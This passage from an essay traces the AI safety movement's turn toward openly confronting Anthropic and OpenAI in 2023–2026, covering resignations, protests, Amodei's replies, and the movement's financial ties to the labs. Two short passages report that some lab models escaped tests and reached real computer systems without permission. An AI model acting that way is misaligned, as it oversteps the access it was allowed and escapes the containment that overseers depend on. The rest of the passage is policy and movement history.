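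Samin also accused Anthropic of misleading people about its non-disparagement agreements. As at OpenAI, people who signed one could not reveal that it existed. Anthropic addressed this publicly only in July 2024, two months after the OpenAI scandal, when Oliver Habryka disclosed that he knew of such agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that Anthropic had used them only in narrow cases and would not enforce them. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, who had signed one, answered that his had very explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence.

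Some commenters objected to Samin's method. One, a friend of people Samin had criticized elsewhere, called his style "spray and pray" and thought it lowered the standard of debate because Samin did not say what harm he feared or what he wanted done instead. This commenter thought a few well-proven breaches would be more useful than a long list that spreads distrust. Another found it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were conspiring to deceive their staff, and thought it more likely that they meant well and sometimes acted against their own mission.

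The charge about pausing would have been more persuasive without the weaker ones, but Samin had a reason to make a list. He argued that if Anthropic's leaders were changing their minds because they were learning, some changes would make the company more cautious and others less, and he found that nearly all of them made it less cautious. That inference requires a large and fair sample of changes, and a list compiled by a critic is not a fair sample.

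### From a resignation to a stock market debut

Protesters gathered outside Anthropic in March 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission, as Huamani (2026) recounted in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted seven messages on X. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.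 He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon left the industry, whereas Leike had moved from OpenAI to a lab he trusted more in 2024.

Coxon was not an ideal critic of Anthropic. He had joined the company only in July, according to a report cited by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, and his job was to train models, not to make them safe. But people who knew the company better supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance of this within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger did not resign. By September 13 Coxon's first post had 169 million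 views, by paddo's count, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

Within the week, Amodei (2026) responded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying "We need to slow down". Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

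The next public attack came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In 2023 Amodei had signed its one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center signed and published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. In an introduction above the signed text, the organizers added that Anthropic's rivals were racing too, but that only Anthropic portrayed itself as a safety company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)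 described the center as joining a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

Soares, Samin and three leaders of PauseAI groups signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). They agreed that Anthropic was misrepresenting itself, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for stopping AI.

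Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on November 19, the largest stock market debut ever. That day more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on RSI. They stood in the rain, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Coxon spoke to them. Police arrested some demonstrators (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026).

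Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike at the same building, where another activist, Guido Reichstadter, had held one in 2025. Callender wanted Anthropic to "stop doing RSI", to stop developing AI, and to spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026). Anthropic was very unlikely to accept these demands, but Callender offered to end the strike if any one of eight conditions was met (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). TechSpot's headline mentioned a demand for a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which Hubinger had already given in his own name.

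### The case for confronting every lab

Supporters of open confrontation argue that a lab with good intentions is still part of the race. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". If several labs think this way, each has a reason to go faster because it trusts itself to be careful. Similarly, in Grace's model, two well-meaning players may both build just because each expects the other to. On this argument, they need a rule that binds them both, and a more conscientious leader at one lab is no substitute for it.

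The movement has also had unusually good private access to the labs, including seats on OpenAI's board, but the race has continued. People worried about AI risk even had a lab of their own in Anthropic, and by 2026 its chief executive was warning that AI was advancing too fast. Defenders of working with the labs can answer that things would have been worse otherwise, but nobody can test that. Critics need only show that access has not stopped the race, and few people on either side would now say that it has.

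The remaining argument is that the public cannot demand protection from a danger it hears about only in softened terms. Coxon accused executives of choosing words for the press that "sound sensible" while they "express fear privately". Hubinger's reply supports the substance of the accusation, since it is hard to think of a company statement as blunt. Amodei called for a slowdown only days after Coxon's posts, but he may already have been drafting that call, so the timing alone does not show that public pressure worked.

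Alexander warned in 2022 that shame works best on the labs capable of feeling it. His objection still applies to the MisAnthropic Statement and Callender's strike, which were both aimed at Anthropic. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI could take the lead. A ban on RSI that covered every lab, which the protesters on November 19 asked for, would avoid the problem. The critics also dispute Alexander's picture of a careful leader. They see Anthropic using its lead to race for RSI, and if they are right, protecting that lead does not provide the extra safety he expected.

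### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic answers that it is creating a "race to the top". If it can show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, its rivals will have to compete on safety too. There is some evidence for this. After Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar safety policies.

Amodei defended the strategy at length in October 2026, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had asked how Anthropic's actions fit its talk of caution. He pointed to deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the loss of the pause commitments. He also objected to a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

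Amodei answered by listing actions that had lost Anthropic money or political favor. The company had backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict safeguards against biological weapons on its models, delayed the release of its Mythos model and supported limits on chip exports. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, said the policy changes had been necessary for flexibility, and admitted that the company could have handled the draft bill better. The actions he listed are missing from Samin's list. They are costly signals of the kind Toner had written about in 2023, and they make it hard to believe that Anthropic's concern for safety is only branding.

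It remains unsettled whether Anthropic's strategy works. Amodei wrote that a race to the top is "hugely more effective" if the company attempting it is at the frontier. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with the fastest lab, which is almost the opposite of what Moskovitz and Singh thought they had heard. The policy's pause commitments would also have let outsiders know when Anthropic would stop regardless of its rivals. If rivals copy the version without those commitments, they are copying a much weaker policy. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic could be the best of the available labs and still not be good enough. In his view, its approach suits a problem that careful, competent engineering can solve, and if the problem is harder than that, the outlook is grim for everyone.

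In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the danger depends on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He also proposed principles for legislation, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full RSI, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei and the people outside his office therefore both wanted a law to restrain RSI, but they disagreed about how strict it should be and what Anthropic should do until it exists.

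### A protest among friends

Karthik Tadepalli went to the November protest and thought it was far too friendly to Anthropic. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) described signs that only insiders would understand. One read "What did METR see?" METR is an independent evaluator, and Anthropic had redacted most of METR's evidence about the pace of the company's research. Another sign read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", which restated Samin's first charge as a personal reproach. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took back the microphone to explain that this meant shutting down RSI. Tadepalli thought a reporter would take the event for a family quarrel.

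He found an explanation in Michel Justen's report on the protest, *Anthropic is running out of friends*. An interviewee named Hu told Justen that the situation was "conflicting because we actually like these people", and that many were thoughtful and of good character. Hu added that well-meaning people had often done great harm because of their position or their naivety. In early 2023 the guest who defended friends at the labs had asked people to criticize organizations, not individuals. By late 2026 protesters were willing to demand a ban on the work their friends did, but many still addressed Anthropic as a company that might respond to moral appeals.

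Tadepalli told them not to worry about losing sympathetic employees. In 2022 he had helped organize a graduate student strike at the University of California. Many of the students liked their advisers and feared damaging the relationship, but the organizers did not soften their message, and the professors he talked to understood that the dispute was not personal. The students, however, could pressure the university by refusing to work. At Anthropic only the employees can do that, and they are the people the protesters are trying not to alienate. Amodei apparently saw some risk that activists would influence them. Tadepalli quoted a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, which reported that some employees had asked whether Anthropic should unilaterally stop training better models, and that Amodei had urged staff to stop listening to outside activists.

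By early December the argument had moved on to civil disobedience. On the tenth day of Callender's strike, Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Reluctant advocates may still believe the danger is urgent, since someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could still think that a barricade would put off the public and the lab employees whose help the movement needs. Alexander had made a similar argument in 2022.

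## Why the norm changed and where the sides still disagree

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out the character and values Claude should have, although he already agreed with much of what protesters would later say outside the company's office. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how much harm it might do. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) defended working with AI labs but conceded far more than Alexander had in 2022.

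### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself had "a serious chance" of causing that or playing an important part in it. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he could see was to get lucky, or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in a hurry, with no chance to learn from a fatal mistake. He did not think medical or economic benefits justified the risk. He thought the only defensible reason to try was that somebody else would do it otherwise, and that a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from trying.

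He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading lab can study dangerous behavior in the newest models, publish what it finds and use its credibility to support regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure of Anthropic's overall benefit than he wanted to be, but he also thought a person can do good inside an organization that does harm. A pause would mostly buy time for safety research, and somebody has to do it. He also didn't think Anthropic had to shut down alone, because some of its competitors planned to press ahead whatever anyone else did.

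One reader on the EA Forum said Carlsmith's essay read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and ignored an obvious alternative, campaigning for a treaty binding every lab. Carlsmith had written that much of his uncertainty was about what else he could be doing, but he chose not to discuss it. His argument is incomplete without that discussion, because the value of taking a job depends on what one gives up to take it.

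Carlsmith himself pointed out another weakness. He was wary of any scenario in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling cost to its business, but some of the actions that would matter most in an emergency, such as supporting a pause or dropping out of the race, are also the most expensive.

### Did the board seat buy safety?

Open Philanthropy had planned to judge its 2017 grant to OpenAI partly by whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what the company did. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel before the board crisis, Karnofsky said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time. He also thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about AI risk than whatever company would have existed in its place. Those judgments are about OpenAI in general, not about any decision that the seat changed.

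Effective altruists on the EA Forum tried to find an example of something Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board had achieved. Someone who had reread the correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky replied that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what any one director achieves. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. That account is secondhand, and outsiders cannot check it.

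The harm is just as hard to estimate. The person who had reread the correspondence was certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and thought it would have raised its next round sooner. A skeptic answered that research is partly luck, so an extra $30 million buys more chances at a result that attracts a billion dollars from Microsoft. In a separate thread, one of the grant's strongest supporters thought the people mattered far more than the money. This supporter guessed that staff with EA motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though the grant was not why most of them worked there. The supporter still thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made.

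The same supporter would happily have accepted an AI race that was 0.001 percent faster in exchange for an OpenAI that was 5 percent more focused on alignment. Their opponent thought a 0.1 percent speedup would do more harm than that extra focus would do good, but admitted that a decent counterargument might change their mind. Neither could measure these quantities.

Open Philanthropy's other review questions are easier to answer. OpenAI remained one of the few leading groups, but agreement about risk did not last. When OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had at the time to alignment, one commenter took this as a sign that the grant had succeeded. But when Leike resigned less than a year later, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

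The day after the board fired Altman, another defender of the grant still considered it a good bet, but worried that Altman might return and remove the safety-minded directors. He returned three days later, and they left. The board's minutes, or accounts from former members if they were allowed to speak freely, could still show whether the seat did any good before then. Neither would show how much faster or slower AI would have advanced without it.

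### Does criticism hurt the careful lab?

Alexander predicted that shame would slow the careful labs and let the others take the lead. Critics have focused first on OpenAI and then on Anthropic, so the prediction can be compared with two cases.

Criticism led OpenAI to release most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. It did not save the safety teams that the company dissolved in 2024, and OpenAI remained a leading lab. By September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But he wrote this after a summer in which AI models had broken out of tests, which is a more likely reason for his view than anything critics had published two years earlier.

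Investors kept funding Anthropic despite the criticism, but the company's research plans changed. It raised another $26 billion privately on top of its record stock market debut, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing to mean that it would accept outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, a former employee, Shaya Zarkesh, credited Anthropic with delaying its next big pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

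If public pressure caused the delay, Alexander was right that the careful lab slows first. But his argument also depends on a less careful lab gaining from the delay, which will happen if OpenAI and Google use the time to pull ahead instead of postponing their own large training runs.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argued that Anthropic feeds the race by believing it is more careful than its competitors. If Anthropic is more likely than they are to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic, even when that means compromising on safety. Staff also have a reason to think badly of competitors, because the case for Anthropic moving fast weakens whenever a competitor behaves responsibly. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to favor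 pushing toward recursive self-improvement.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

Zarkesh's best example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast the underlying models are improving. OpenAI released them with no assurance that other labs would do the same, and Zarkesh took this as a conciliatory gesture that could help the labs agree on a shared limit on how fast they develop AI. Zarkesh conceded that the measure is only a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may have chosen one that suits it. Even so, the offer is awkward for selective critics because it came from a lab they had written off.

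Distrust of competitors can be justified even when people have a motive for it. OpenAI did hide its non-disparagement agreements, and Carlsmith was probably right that some developers would ignore any invitation to slow down. Zarkesh's argument is strongest against people at Anthropic who have stopped checking whether their distrust is justified.

### Do money and friendship keep people quiet?

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists were too closely tied to the labs to restrain them and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wanted "humanists" to lead instead.

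Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued all their shares at about $99.3 billion before the company's stock market debut. At the debut price, the pledged portion alone is worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). One percent of the pledge would be 37 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

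None of this measures what effective altruists own. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) points out that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, although Time had found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. The founders' total also leaves out employees' shares and anything early investors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz still hold.

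The pledge may matter more to Williams's charge than ownership does. It is voluntary and revocable, the founders have not settled who will receive the money, and nonprofits are already preparing for it. Any charity that hopes for a share, even one with no connection to EA, has a reason not to offend the founders.

Insiders have still become more outspoken. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that it was hard "to truly let our values govern our actions", Global News reported. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026).

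Marks and Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed that the technology was dangerous, while Coxon and Zarkesh, who had left, questioned whether the company should be racing to build it. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this difference if employees felt freer to criticize AI than to criticize their employer.

Money is only one possible reason. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) described joining the company in a junior role in 2022. A recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he was not sure whether the job depended on it. He soon doubted that the company's alignment research would work on stronger models. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism and he could not win any of the arguments, so he suppressed his doubts. He published these memories more than three years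 later and left out whatever he thought would violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

To protect himself in advance, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that it would approve what he wrote about his work there, and that he could write freely on everything else as long as he spoke only for himself. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, someone who worked at Anthropic said they could not recall ever thinking about the financial side when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another participant replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

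Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. What they do after that will be a rough test of whether equity keeps them quiet. If it does, more of them should speak up once they have sold. If they are protecting friendships, or simply agree with the company, little will change.

### What does confrontation cost?

In September 2026 the Trump administration turned on EA by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the network of EA-linked groups that want tougher rules the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

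The order of events does not support blaming the protesters for this. The officials were responding to calls for a slowdown from AI leaders, including Amodei and Altman, and the large protest at Anthropic was still two months away. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained instead that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Even if the movement had stuck to private persuasion, it would still have had close ties to a company the administration disliked.

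The attacks do not seem to have calmed public fears about AI. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The attacks may do more harm in Congress, where support for AI rules had begun to cross party lines. That support could break up if one party comes to see safety as the other's cause.

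Opponents can also use critics' ties to EA to dismiss them. Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) portrayed Coxon as a longtime believer in AI doom whose network had helped him stage his exit, though Goertzel thought Coxon's fear was sincere.

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had written about extinction risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

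Transformer's article argued that organizing gives angry people something better to do, and that if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalized people, decades of climate activism would have led to more violence. That is reasonable as a claim about averages, but one person acting alone can still burn down a house. Safety groups have sometimes acted on this worry. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He later said he regretted the language.

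Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects to a mass movement on more strategic grounds. He thinks safety advocates' best assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. He also expects that a campaign that takes up everyone's worries about AI would eventually drop the issue of extinction. Popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centers, may do little about superintelligence.

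Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the people who take part will shape the law. A political fund backed by AI executives and investors has reported raising more than $75 million. Sherman, who now runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, told advocates who avoid popular causes that they are "stuck."

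Polls partly support both sides. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. This is consistent with the Politico result, since people can think a danger is real and still care more about their jobs. The low ranking means that Leicht is right to expect pressure to trade away measures against extinction, and that McCoy is right that advocates have little to bargain with on their own. The laws that such coalitions win will show whether they keep rules on the most dangerous systems.

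### What changed people's minds?

It is hard to measure how far opinion has moved. In a survey from about 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts described the big mistakes they thought the community was making, mainly overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect something had gone wrong. Alexander had opened his defense of the labs with much the same comparison two years earlier.

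The survey covered mistakes in general, not pauses or lab jobs, and 17 prominent people cannot represent the movement. Votes on the EA Forum are even weaker evidence of its views. At one count, 16 readers disagreed and 3 agreed with the commenter who attacked Carlsmith's decision, but Carlsmith's essay had 6 votes against it and 3 in favor.

The dates of the main events are more useful, because a cause has to come before its effect.

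| Possible cause | Pause letter, March 2023 | Turn against OpenAI, 2023–24 | Break with Anthropic, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken trust | Too late to explain it | Strong fit, after the secret agreements | Partial fit, since Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitments only after much of the criticism |
| Lost access | Too late to explain it | Strong fit, after November 2023 | Poor fit, since safety researchers were still joining |
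| Faster AI progress | Strong fit, after GPT-4 | Weak fit, since every lab was advancing | Strong fit, with RSI in sight |
| A wider audience | Strong fit, after ChatGPT | Partial fit | Strong fit |
| New people | Partial fit, since PauseAI began that spring | Weak fit, since many critics were former staff | Partial fit |

AI progress and public attention explain when the norm changed better than anything the labs did wrong, but they don't explain why critics targeted one lab over another. Broken promises explain that choice. Lost access probably mattered only at OpenAI, where critics no longer had a relationship to protect. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in the same season that Samin was telling Anthropic's staff to decide what would make them leave.

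The wider audience also changed what criticism could achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but in February 2026 they hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Sherman had spent his career in television and knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. Newcomers like him helped make the protests larger, but people who had been in the field for years wrote most of the arguments.

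Some of the change may come from people leaving. The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes a view that EA is a legacy movement, set to fade as the AI safety movement grows. If those most comfortable with the labs take jobs there and stop calling themselves effective altruists, the people who remain will be more hostile to the labs on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. But Zarkesh, who left Anthropic with some reservations, became far more convinced of them after hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, safety researchers and journalists.
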